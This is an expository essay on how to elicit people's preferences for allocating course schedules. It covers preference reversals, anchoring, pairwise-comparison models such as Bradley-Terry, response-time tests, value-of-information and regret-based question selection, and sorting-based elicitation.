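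Seeing the alternatives helped Hsee's students, who gave dollar values in both conditions, so these results are not all evidence for comparison queries. In two of his experiments, students who saw both products first said which they would pay more for and then gave a price for each. Only two students in one experiment and four in the other gave prices that contradicted their choice. An asker who wants numbers can therefore avoid much of this problem by showing several options on one page, or by explaining what a good and a bad value of each feature would be.

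Course ratings are already partly comparative, since Wharton students rated each section relative to their favourite. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate judgement as the two ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one at a time remember the earlier ones. But the students did not have to compare whole schedules when they entered their ratings, so they could easily miss features of a schedule such as long gaps between classes.

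### How fine a scale can people use?

Even a person who understands every feature may not be able to use all 101 points on a scale. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (George Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people judged one stimulus at a time. In one, listeners heard single tones and identified each by a number. They rarely confused two or three tones, but with more than about six they made so many mistakes that extra tones added no information. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness. The average across the senses was about 2.6 bits per judgement, or six to seven levels. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helped, but people can detect much smaller differences when they hear two tones in succession.

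If the same limit applied to courses, a rating from 0 to 100 would carry well under half of the 6.7 bits it could carry in theory. Seven evenly spaced levels would be about 17 points apart, so rounding to the nearest level would typically shift a rating by about 5 points. If two schedules had five courses each and none in common, the ten rounding errors would typically shift the difference between their totals by about 15 points. That is enough to misrank close schedules, but too small to explain most of the contradictions at Wharton, where the median contradiction had the wrong schedule ahead by 38 points.

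Miller's limit may also be too strict for courses. It applies to stimuli that differ in one respect, and he reports that listeners could distinguish about 150 sounds that varied in six respects. Students could also look back at their earlier ratings, which listeners in a tone experiment can't do. On the other hand, each tone had a correct label, and the listeners could practise.

### Orderly numbers from an arbitrary start

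Coarse numbers may still be roughly right, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that the whole scale of a person's values can depend on an irrelevant number. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might really have to buy.

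Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Offers for the other products also differed widely. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and an expensive wine above a cheaper one. Their relative values made sense even though the overall level of their offers was partly arbitrary.

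Later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak anchoring when they used similar methods with ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, which asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original experiment is therefore better evidence that anchors can affect stated values than that the effect is usually so large.

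An arbitrary overall level in a student's ratings would do little harm when assigning schedules with equal numbers of courses, because doubling all her ratings or raising them all by the same amount leaves the order of her schedules unchanged. Anchors would do more harm if she rated half the courses on Monday and the rest on Friday with a different starting point in mind, since the courses from one day would then look better than they should. Anchors would also matter to an auctioneer, who adds up different people's values.

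Numbers built from choices have these problems too. A standard gamble consists entirely of choices, yet Chajewska and colleagues reported that its result depends on the order of the questions. The result also depends on how people treat probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates from 1992 imply that a typical person treats a 90 percent chance of a prize as if it were about 71 percent. If a patient does the same, and the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, she will be indifferent between a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the best outcome and a condition worth about 0.71 to her, and the interviewer would record the condition's value as 0.9.

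### Does a contradiction mean the choice was right?

When a student's numbers contradict her choice, researchers usually side with the choice. There are several possible reasons for this, of different strength.

One argument for trusting choices over stated prices is that choices agree with each other. In the experiment with sure amounts, 90 percent of the classified reversals involved three choices that fitted a single ranking and at least one price that didn't fit the choices. But choices could also agree because they share a bias. Someone who always chooses by the most important feature will never produce a cycle, even if she neglects the others. Consistency is even weaker evidence for prices, because sorting options by price always gives a consistent ranking, even if the prices came from a social security number.

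Another reason is that people see both options when they choose, so they can judge features that would mean little alone. The dictionary with more entries is surely the better purchase for a student who wants to look things up. But comparing options side by side can exaggerate their differences. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that people often choose by comparing options and then live with only the one they chose. In one of its experiments, people could recall a success and eat a small chocolate, or recall a failure and eat a larger one. Most chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Yet among people who were assigned a task instead of choosing, those who recalled a success and ate the small chocolate were happier.

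A student could make the same mistake. If the professor in one schedule has a teaching score of 3.6 and the professor in the other has 3.4, the gap is obvious on the screen, but she may never notice it in the classroom. Her separate ratings of the two courses might then predict her satisfaction better than her choice does. Hsee's dictionaries and the chocolates support opposite conclusions about whether to trust the choice, and which example fits a given case depends on whether the feature matters when there is nothing to compare it with. The number of entries in a dictionary does matter, because the owner can't look up a missing word whether or not she has seen a larger dictionary.

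The best reason to trust students' choices at Wharton is that the school was trying to measure whether they would envy a classmate's schedule or complain that the computer had picked the wrong one. Both involve comparing two schedules, so a student's direct choice between them measures her complaint, even if she would have been equally happy with either once term began. Her choice is weaker evidence of which schedule would have been better for her.

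### Constructed or discovered preferences

Many psychologists conclude from preference reversals that people often have no preference until they are asked, and then construct one from whatever the question makes prominent, so a different question produces a different preference. On this view, there may be no answer to whether the price or the choice was the error.

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit the effect, proposed an alternative called the discovered preference hypothesis. He accepted that people's first answers to unfamiliar questions are often impulsive and biased. But he argued that with practice, feedback and real incentives, people learn what they want and their answers come to reflect stable preferences.

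In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions, so that participants could see the results of their bids. After several repetitions, the usual lopsided pattern of reversals largely disappeared. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether with reducing an effect that had survived Grether and Plott's earlier changes of method. Their own explanation combines both sides of the older argument, attributing the effect partly to how the kind of answer affects the valuation and the rest to random variation in choice.

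Incentives alone aren't enough to prevent reversals, which were more common with real money in Grether and Plott's experiment. Repetition alone isn't enough either. Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 men answer everything three times, with reminders and for money, and the men still produced reversals. But after some practice rounds with other bets, they saw no results until they had named all their prices. Combining incentives with repeated feedback on the same bets seems to help.

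But people can change their prices in response to market feedback without learning what they want. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If everyone's price for the long shot falls towards the market price, reversals will become rarer even if nobody has discovered a preference. An experimenter could test whether people are discovering preferences or copying the market by showing similar people different market prices. Their valuations should converge if they are discovering preferences and stay apart if they are copying. The drift that Loomes and colleagues found counts against the discovered preference hypothesis, at least as a complete account of why reversals fade.

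The two views disagree less about a student filling in a form for the first time. Plott wouldn't expect her initial answers to be reliable, because she has had no practice, will take each course only once, and gets feedback only on the schedule she receives. But the disagreement affects what the school should do next. If she has a preference to discover, trial runs, a list of her top-ranked schedules and time to revise should make her ratings and choices agree. If she constructs her answers, they may still end up agreeing, but the result could depend on which question she saw first. A school could check whether the order matters by having half its students rate courses before comparing schedules and the other half do the reverse, then letting both groups revise until their answers agree.

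## Estimating values from comparison answers

A student's comparisons directly give an order of her options, and enough of them can also give numerical values. People choose less reliably between options that are close in value. So if a student picks one schedule over another nine times out of ten, those two are probably further apart in value for her than two schedules she chooses between almost at random. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a method of measurement on this idea in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a slightly different version in 1952. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) describes these as still the two most popular models for comparisons.

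### From values to answers and back

Both are random utility models, in which a person chooses the option with the higher value after random noise is added. Each option has a fixed hidden value *w*. When the person compares A with B, noise shifts the difference between their values, and she chooses A if the result is positive. The probability that she chooses A is

*F*((*w*A − *w*B)/σ)

where σ is the size of the noise and *F* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the two values are the same. In Thurstone's model the noise has a normal distribution, so *F* is the cumulative normal curve. In the Bradley-Terry model, *F*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

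Suppose schedules A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a student, and σ is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she will choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 percent. The probability is the same for B over C, because it depends only on the difference in value. For A over C it is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 percent. A gap of one point gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of two points gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

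With the same σ, Thurstone's model predicts 84 and 98 percent, but most of the difference between the two models comes from their units. If σ is 1.7, Thurstone's model predicts 72 and 88 percent. After this rescaling, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so it rarely matters which model the asker uses.

The asker has to infer the values from the answers, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose the student chooses A over B in seven of ten comparisons. If the gap is 1, the probability of her particular sequence of answers is 0.73⁷ × 0.27³, or about 0.0022. If the gap is 2, it is 0.88⁷ × 0.12³, or about 0.0007. Her answers are about three times as probable with a gap of 1. The best fit is a gap of about 0.85, for which the model predicts that she chooses A 70 percent of the time.

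With more options, a computer adjusts all the values together to maximise the sum, over every answer, of

log *F*((*w*chosen − *w*rejected)/σ)

In both models, this sum has no lower peaks where the search for the maximum could get stuck. Adding 10 to every value doesn't change the differences between them, so the asker has to fix the overall level, usually by making the values average zero. The comparisons also have to link all the options, at least indirectly. If the student had compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, the model would add the two one-point gaps and predict that she chooses A over C 88 percent of the time.

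### The unit is the person's own noise

The models estimate the gap in value between two options from how consistently a person chooses between them, so the estimate depends on how careful she is as well as on what she wants. Suppose two students both value schedule A 20 points above schedule B, but σ is 10 for the first and 20 for the second. The first will choose A 88 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. The model will estimate a gap of 2 for the first student and 1 for the second, although the true gap is the same. The first student may just have read the course descriptions more closely.

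The method can't estimate values for a student who never makes a mistake. If she chooses A over B ten times out of ten, a larger gap between their values always makes her answers more probable, so there is no best estimate of the gap. If she also always chooses B over C, values of 100, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit her answers as well as 100, 99 and 0 do, so we can tell only how she ranks them.

The same thing happens if a student answers each question once and her answers contain no cycles. Some set of values then ranks every pair the way she did, and stretching those values further apart always improves the fit. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every value lies between −*B* and *B*, where *B* is known. They prove that the worst-case error has no limit if *B* can be arbitrarily large. In their crowdsourcing experiments, they chose the noise level σ by fitting the model to two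 thirds of the answers at a time and checking which value of σ best predicted the rest. But for a student whose answers never vary, the estimated distances mostly reflect the limit the asker imposed.

Even if a student would give the same answers every time, her comparisons of bundles can still reveal how far apart her values for individual courses are. Suppose her preferences are additive and she prefers {*b*, *c*} to {*a*}, and {*a*} to {*b*, *d*}. The gap between *a* and *b* must be smaller than the value of *c* and larger than the value of *d*. Such comparisons seem a better basis for estimating course values than the frequency of her mistakes, if her preferences are roughly additive.

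### When some pairs are noisier than others

The estimated distances are also wrong if the noise differs between pairs, as it does when some pairs are harder to compare. Suppose a student values A 20 points above B and C 20 points above D, but A and B share four courses while C and D share none. She might choose A over B 88 percent of the time and C over D only 73 percent, because the first comparison is easier. The Bradley-Terry model would estimate the first gap to be twice as large as the second.

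The problem is worst when one option is obviously better. Almost everyone will choose a phone plan over an identical one that costs five cents more, so the model will place the two far apart in value, even though nobody would care much which one they got.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, consider the assumptions of both models too strong and study a model with weaker ones. It requires, roughly, that if one option ranks above another, it does at least as well as the other against any third option. This model can predict choices, but it has no hidden values, so it can't be used to estimate how far apart the options are.

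The phone plans can violate even this condition. Suppose someone always chooses the cheaper plan over its near-identical twin, and chooses each of them over a third plan 60 percent of the time. The twin ranks above the third plan, but the third plan beats the cheaper plan 40 percent of the time and the twin never does.

Assumptions about noise can also change what researchers conclude from the same data. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman in which the data favoured alternatives to expected utility assuming the same noise in every pair. When the noise could vary between pairs, none of the alternatives improved on expected utility.

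Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that we can't even tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher average value unless we assume something about the shape of the noise. Suppose a student finds schedule X one point better than Y on 60 percent of days, and Y three points better than X on the other 40 percent. She usually chooses X, but Y is better by 0.6 points on average. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model rule this out by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

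Hidden values also can't represent a cycle. If a student chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, the best-fitting values are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. If some of the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues identified are genuine preferences, collecting more answers won't enable the model to represent them.

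### What response times add

*Time Will Tell* proposes recording how long each answer takes. The theory assumes that people answer faster when they perceive a larger difference in value at that moment, including the noise. In the example of X and Y, the student should answer quickly on the days she chooses Y, because Y is then far ahead. If she is slow on those days, Y's lead can't be that large, and X may be better on average after all.

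This leads to a test that works for noise of any shape. Suppose the student chooses X with probability *p*. X has at least as high an average value as Y if, for every time limit *t*,

*F*Y(*t*) ≤ (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × *F*X(*t*)

where *F*X(*t*) is the share of her X choices that took no longer than *t*, and *F*Y(*t*) is the same for Y. Put more simply, X must have at least as many choices as Y within any time limit, which is essentially the condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used to look for real cycles. Large perceived leads for X are then at least as common as equally large leads for Y, so the average can't favour Y.

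Suppose she chooses X over Y in 60 of 100 comparisons. If 10 of her X choices and 15 of her Y choices took less than two seconds, the test is inconclusive, even though she chose X more often overall. If instead 20 of her X choices and 10 of her Y choices were that fast, and X also had at least as many choices as Y within every other time limit, the test would show that X is at least as good as Y on average.

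Response times can also help predict answers to questions that nobody asked. Take the student who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the school has asked her many times about A and B and about A and C, but never about B and C. If the noise is symmetric and the same in every pair, the school can predict her choices between B and C without knowing the exact shape of the noise:

1. Among her comparisons of A with B, find the time limit within which she chose A in exactly half of all the comparisons.
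2. Among her comparisons of A with C, count how often she chose A within that limit.

The second figure is the prediction for how often she will choose B over C. In this example it would be 73 percent, which is correct. The time limit in the first step corresponds to a perceived lead of one point, because A's true lead over B is one point and symmetric noise pushes the perceived lead above that half the time. A's true lead over C is two points and B's is one, so A's perceived lead over C exceeds one point exactly as often as B's exceeds zero.

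If the noise is symmetric but differs between pairs, response times can still show that she prefers B to C, though not how often she will choose it. Comparing her average times isn't reliable. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the comparison should instead use the (1 − *p*)/*p* percentile of the times she took to choose A. With *p* at 73 percent against B and 88 percent against C, these are the 37th and 14th percentiles. At each of these times, A's perceived lead was exactly twice its true lead, so the slower time is for the option closer to A in value.

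The abstract of the published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports "remarkable prediction accuracy" for the method. But the method needs the distribution of response times for each pair, and a student choosing courses will answer most questions only once. In surveys, many people's answers can replace one person's repeated answers. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to learn the preferences of groups, but a school has to know what each student wants.

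Reading time is another problem, mainly for predictions about a third option. If a student takes longer over C because its courses are unfamiliar, the method will treat the delay as a sign that C is close in value to A. The test for a single pair isn't much affected, because it compares the times of different answers to the same question.

### Comparisons against scores

An asker who wants numerical values could also request scores directly, so it matters which kind of answer gives better estimates. Suppose she can collect *n* answers about *d* options. If she asks for scores, each option gets *n*/*d* of them. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σc, averaging an option's scores gives an expected squared error of σc² × *d*/*n*. With 10 courses, 50 scores and a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected squared error is 45, so the typical error is a little under 7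 points.

Shah and colleagues compared this in 2014 with the error from comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, under Thurstone's model. They used the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimation method when the true values are the hardest ones for it. If *n* is large enough, the minimax squared error per option from comparisons is between

0.0008κ × σ² × *d*/*n* and (5/κ²) × σ² × *d*/*n*

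where κ = Φ(2*B*/σ) × (1 − Φ(2*B*/σ)) and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

For both methods, the error is proportional to the number of options divided by the number of answers. Comparisons therefore don't become less accurate relative to numerical answers as the number of options grows, even though each comparison carries at most one bit. Which method is better depends on the noise in each kind of answer and on how widely the values are spread.

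The theorem hardly ever shows which method is better. If the values lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, κ is about 0.022, which makes the lower constant 0.000018 and the upper one about 10,000. Comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if σc is more than about 100, and scores only if σc is less than about 0.004. Since the values span only two points, any realistic σc falls between these limits.

The later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, doesn't close the gap. It doesn't specify the constants, and Shah and colleagues leave tightening them to future work. The proofs in the 2015 version include numbers, but these don't give a tighter lower bound.

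In their simulations, with *B* and σ both set to 1 and comparisons covering all pairs, the squared error per option was at most about 9 times σ² × *d*/*n*, whereas the theorem allows a multiplier of 10,000. A standard large-sample approximation gives similar results, with a multiplier of about 0.8 when all the options are nearly equal in value and below 4 when no two are more than 2σ apart.

For nearly equal options, comparisons are therefore more informative per answer than numerical scores if σ is less than about 1.13 times σc. If a person compared two options by scoring each in her head, the errors in the two scores would combine and σ would be about 1.41 times σc. Direct comparison must be about a fifth less noisy than this to be more informative than scoring, which seems achievable but depends on the task.

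All of these results assume many answers. The published theorem requires at least two comparisons of every pair, or 600 comparisons for 25 courses. Students in the Wharton experiment answered at most 19. With so few answers, the estimates depend heavily on what else the asker knows or assumes about the student.

### Measuring the noise first

Shah and colleagues recommend running a small pilot of both kinds of question on items whose true values the asker knows, and choosing a method based on the noise in each. Suppose two items differ by 10 points and people pick the larger one 84 percent of the time. Thurstone's model then implies that σ is 10. If people's scores typically miss the true value by 15 points, σc is 15. For options within 10 points of each other, comparisons would need between a third and a half as many answers as scoring would. But if each comparison took three times as long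 as a score, scoring would be quicker overall.

A pilot has to be fairly large to be useful. If people get 17 of 20 comparisons right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. With a known gap of 10 points, σ could then be between about 5 and 32, a range that may be too wide for choosing a method.

Even a large pilot on factual questions may provide little evidence about preferences. Shah and colleagues revised the error rates from the 2014 version of their crowdsourcing paper before publishing it. In the published paper, comparing still produced far fewer errors than scoring for the areas of circles, 6 percent versus 17 percent. But for product taglines, the task closest to preferences, the error rate rose from 29 to 44 percent for comparing and from 31 to 42 percent for scoring. The claim that comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks therefore no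 longer holds.

They also cut the error rate for scoring distances between cities from 46 percent to 20 percent. The published paper still reports that estimates from five people's scores barely recovered the order of the distances. That is hard to reconcile with individual scores that ordered 80 percent of pairs correctly.

For taglines and search results, "error" only meant disagreement between people, which is a poor measure of the noise in one person's answers. To measure that noise, a school would have to ask each student the same questions twice. This works reasonably well for scores. If a student's two ratings of a course typically differ by 14 points, the noise in each rating is about 14/√2, or 10 points.

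Repeated comparisons are harder to interpret. A student who changes 15 percent of her answers may have little noise in her judgments and be comparing schedules she values almost equally, or have a lot of noise and be comparing schedules she values very differently. To express the noise in points, the school needs to know the gaps in value between the schedules, and it would have to get these from the ratings whose accuracy it is trying to judge.

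Repetition also misses errors that the student makes every time, like those in the betting experiments. A school could instead test both methods against an outcome it cares about, such as whether students keep their schedules or try to swap courses after the first week. That takes longer than a pilot, and students can only react to the schedules they received.

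## Choosing which pairs to ask about

There are 53,130 ways to choose five courses out of 25, before ruling out timetable clashes. Sorting all of these schedules would take about 757,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, a student would need 88 days of answering non-stop. Just finding her favourite, by comparing each schedule with the best one so far, would take 53,129 comparisons, while students in the Wharton experiment answered at most 19.

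If her preferences are additive, 25 numbers determine the whole ranking. Additive values can produce fewer than 2^590 rankings of the schedules, so about 590 yes-or-no answers could identify hers if each answer halved the remaining possibilities. That is far fewer than she would need to give without additivity, but still about 30 times as many as the Wharton students gave. An asker who wants to rely on comparisons therefore has to make stronger assumptions about the person's preferences or ask only the questions that matter most for the decision.

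### Preferences along a line

Suppose a class could start at any of 25 times, every half hour from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Sorting 25 unrelated options takes at least 84 comparisons in the worst case. But a student's preferences are probably single-peaked, meaning that the student has a favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction.

To find the favourite, the asker has the student compare two neighbouring times in the middle of the day. If she prefers 2:00 to 2:30, her favourite is 2:00 or earlier. Five questions like this are enough to find her favourite. Her second choice must be the time just before or just after it, so one comparison settles it. Each later choice is also between two times. The full ranking takes at most 28 comparisons.

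The asker needs even fewer comparisons if the student ranks times only by their distance from her ideal time, so that an hour too early is as bad as an hour too late. Her choice between 10:00 and 1:00 then shows whether her ideal is before or after 11:30, the midpoint. Pairs of the 25 times have only 47 different midpoints, so six comparisons are enough to place her ideal among them. Unevenly spaced times could have as many as 300 midpoints, and nine comparisons would be enough.

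*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* shows that the number of comparisons needed for *m* options grows in proportion to *m* log *m* if preferences can take any form, to *m* if they are single-peaked, and to log *m* if people rank options by distance and the asker knows each option's numerical position. If the asker doesn't know the order of the options along the line, one other person's full ranking is enough to keep the number proportional to *m*, provided that both people's preferences are single-peaked along that line.

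These savings depend on voters' preferences being single-peaked, and Conitzer knew of no study of how often they are. The assumption is reasonable for start times or budget sizes, but whole schedules differ in too many ways to be ordered along a line.

### Dividing items without learning the rankings

An asker who only wants a fair allocation may need far fewer answers. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies allocations that are envy-free up to one item (EF1), meaning that if anyone envies another person's bundle, removing a single item from it would end the envy.

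The case of two people shows why a few comparisons can be enough. Suppose two sisters inherit 1,000 items. The executor lays them out in a row and asks the older sister whether she prefers the first 500 or the last 500. Ten questions like this, each splitting the row at a different point, find the item at which her preference switches from the right-hand part to the left-hand part. The executor sets that item aside, asks her which of the two remaining parts she prefers, and adds the item to the other one. The younger sister then takes the part she prefers, which brings the total to 12 comparisons. Whichever part is left for the older sister, she either doesn't envy her sister or would stop envying her if her sister gave up that one item.

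With more people, a division that suits one of them may leave several others wanting the same bundle. Researchers had found methods for up to three people in which the number of comparisons grows only with log *m*. Lin and colleagues proved that this is possible for any fixed number of people, with a method that takes a number of comparisons at most proportional to *n*⁸ log *m* for *n* people. Surprisingly, checking whether a given allocation meets the same standard can take a number of comparisons proportional to *m*, even for two people with identical preferences.

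The result is of little practical use for large groups. Lin and colleagues mention a real case in which ten siblings divided about 1,400 items. For ten people, *n*⁸ is 100 million. If the siblings took turns picking their favourite remaining item, the allocation would also be envy-free up to one item, and they would need only about 126,000 comparisons even if each of them sorted all the items first. The method also assumes that preferences are additive and that people can compare bundles of hundreds of items without error. A school couldn't use the method directly, because it doesn't limit how many items each person receives.

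### The value of an answer

A school that wants to give each student a good schedule can ignore any question whose answer wouldn't change which schedule she gets. Suppose it has to give a student schedule A or schedule B. It believes A is worth 70 points to her and B is equally likely to be worth 50 or 80. B is worth 65 on average, so without asking, the school would give her A. If it asks which she prefers, half the time it will learn that B is better and give her a schedule worth 80. The average value of her schedule rises from 70 to 75, so the question is worth 5 points.

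Now suppose that the alternative to A is schedule C, which is equally likely to be worth 30 or 72. The school is just as unsure what she will answer, but asking would raise the average only from 70 to 71. Asking about two schedules she can't get is worth nothing, unless her answer also reveals something about schedules she can get. In general, the value of information from a question with two possible answers is

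*P*(1) × *V*(1) + *P*(2) × *V*(2) − *V*(now)

where *P*(1) and *P*(2) are the probabilities of the two answers, *V*(1) and *V*(2) are the expected values of the best decision after each answer, and *V*(now) is the expected value of the best decision without asking.

Chajewska and colleagues used this rule to choose standard-gamble questions for pregnant women considering prenatal tests:

1. Estimate how likely different values are for a new patient, based on what earlier patients said.
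2. Find the best recommendation given those probabilities.
3. Estimate how much she would lose on average if the interview stopped now, and stop if the loss is small enough.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information, rule out any values that contradict her answer, and return to step 2.

A test of the method used values that 51 women had reported in an earlier study. With the looser of two stopping rules, the method asked an average of between 2.3 and 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and never more than 16. The full interview would take about 490 questions. The average loss from the method's recommendations was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.28. With the stricter rule, the average number of questions rose to between 5.9 and 9, and the largest loss fell to 0.087.

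The questions were also easier than the last ones in an ordinary standard gamble, which fall close to the patient's point of indifference. In this test, the probability was on average 0.41 away from that point in the first question and still 0.13 away in the third.

However, a computer worked out the answers from the women's recorded values, so there were no mistakes. A real patient's mistake could be serious, because the method would permanently rule out her true values. The rule also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful together but not separately.

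### Limiting the worst loss

The value of information depends on the probabilities the asker starts with. A school with no data on earlier students may not trust its probabilities, so it can instead consider how badly each decision could turn out. Suppose it knows only that A is worth 70 points and B is worth between 50 and 80. If it gives the student A, she could lose up to 10 points compared with the better choice. If it gives her B, she could lose up to 20. These figures are the maximum regret of each decision, and a school that wants to minimize maximum regret should choose A.

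Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, tested three ways of choosing questions to reduce this regret. They also used standard gambles, but an asker could apply the same idea to pairs of schedules. The most cautious way is to ask the question that reduces regret the most if the less helpful answer comes back. It did very badly in a simulated auction with 27 possible decisions, where every run got stuck after at most five questions because each remaining question had at least one answer that wouldn't reduce regret. At that point, the decisions were on average 0.3 worse than the best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

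The method that worked best weighs both possible answers to a question by how likely they are. After five questions, its decisions were on average less than 0.1 worse than the best ones. After 20, it could also guarantee an average loss of less than 0.1. Random questions did reasonably well in this small problem but fell further behind in one with 81 decisions.

This method uses probabilities only to choose questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the asker may need more questions, but the guaranteed limit on the loss still holds. By contrast, wrong probabilities could make Chajewska and colleagues' method stop too early. The guarantee requires correct answers, and Wang and Boutilier's simulated users never made mistakes.

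### A test on people

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested whether carefully chosen comparisons work better with real people. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine working at a hospital in May 2020 and helping decide which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds. There were 25 possible policies, and the workers saw 14 outcomes for each, such as the number of life-years saved and the chance of survival in each of six age groups.

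Each person answered ten comparisons chosen by a computer and ten random ones. About half saw the random ones first, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets to reduce the first set's influence on the second. The computer chose questions by a rule similar to minimising regret. After each answer, it worked out which values still fitted the person's answers, then picked the question that would let it recommend the policy with the highest guaranteed value. The rule allowed for some inconsistent answers. Johnston and colleagues had computed the next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of answers in advance, so nobody had to wait.

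The computer then recommended one policy based on answers to the ten chosen questions and another based on answers to the ten random ones, using the same rule for both. In the last question, people compared the two recommendations. Johnston and colleagues excluded careless respondents, which left 193 people. Of these, 38 said they were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were identical. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy from the chosen questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

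Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21 percent advantage, which is the lead of 33 people divided by 155. That means the chosen questions won for 61 percent of the people with a preference. This is good evidence that choosing questions carefully helps, but the benefit is moderate, and random questions often did as well or better.

The true benefit may be larger, since careless answers to the last question would push the result towards 50 percent. People took 6.5 minutes on average to answer 21 comparisons and three puzzles, which isn't long for comparing policies with 14 outcomes each. But the experiment doesn't measure how much better the winning policies were, because people only said which one they preferred.

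### Sorting a short list

Soumalias and colleagues designed a simpler rule for choosing schedules to compare, which they call online binary insertion sort. It uses a computer model that predicts how much a student will like each schedule, based at first on her course ratings. It also uses estimated course prices to work out which schedules she can afford. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the student to compare the two affordable schedules with the highest predicted values, and start a list with the one she prefers on top.
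2. Find the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that isn't on the list.
3. Ask her to compare it with the schedule in the middle of the list.
4. If she prefers the new schedule, keep only the top half of the list as possible places for it. Otherwise, keep only the bottom half. Compare the new schedule with the middle of the remaining half, and continue until only one place is left.
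5. Put the new schedule there, update the predictions and return to step 2.

Suppose the list has seven schedules. The student compares the new one with the fourth and prefers the new one. She then compares it with the second and prefers the second. Finally, she compares it with the third, and those three answers are enough to place it relative to all seven.

Adding a schedule to a list of *l* schedules takes at most log₂(*l* + 1) questions, rounded up. Adding the tenth takes at most four and settles nine pairs. Building the whole list of ten takes at most 25 questions and settles all 45 pairs. The most efficient way to sort ten options takes 22 questions in the worst case, but with this method the student can stop at any time and still have a usable list.

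The figure of 45 slightly overstates the method's benefit. The student gives only 25 answers, and the rest follows from assuming that her preferences are transitive. The number of settled pairs also doesn't show whether the school learned anything new from her answers. In a simulation, the predictions matched students' answers to the sorting questions only 50 to 60 percent of the time, so most answers were informative. When the school asked about random pairs of affordable schedules, the predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time after just five questions.

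Soumalias and colleagues also tried asking students to compare their favourite schedule so far with the best remaining one according to the model. The table shows students' average utility under each rule, on a scale where 100 is the average they would get if the school knew their true preferences.

| Questions per student | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 41.5 |
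| 10 random pairs | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| 10 against the favourite so far | 86.7 | 46.3 |
| 10 from sorting | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| 20 random pairs | 80.9 | 44.1 |
| 20 against the favourite so far | 88.8 | 47.7 |
| 20 from sorting | 90.2 | 55.1 |

Most of the improvement in average utility comes from asking about schedules that the student might want and could get. With ten questions, comparing against the favourite raised the average by 6.8 points over random pairs, and sorting added another 0.9. When the simulation had more seats, sorting had no advantage in average utility after 20 questions. Sorting mattered more for the worst-off student, whose utility after ten questions was 5.9 points higher than with comparisons against the favourite.

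One possible reason is that a student may not get her favourite schedule once the school sets the final prices. If the school has compared every new schedule only with her favourite, it knows little about how she ranks the rest. A sorted list also shows which schedule should come next.

### When an answer is wrong

Because sorting asks no redundant questions, it can't reveal a cycle. Even a student who answers at random will produce a perfectly consistent list.

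A single mistake can also put several pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the list has nine schedules, and the student likes the new one better than all of them. She compares it with the fifth and picks the fifth by mistake. The school then looks for a place among the bottom four. She correctly prefers the new schedule to the seventh and then to the sixth, so it ends up just below the fifth. The list now ranks it below five schedules that she likes less. The school will never discover the mistake, because it has no reason to ask about the first four.

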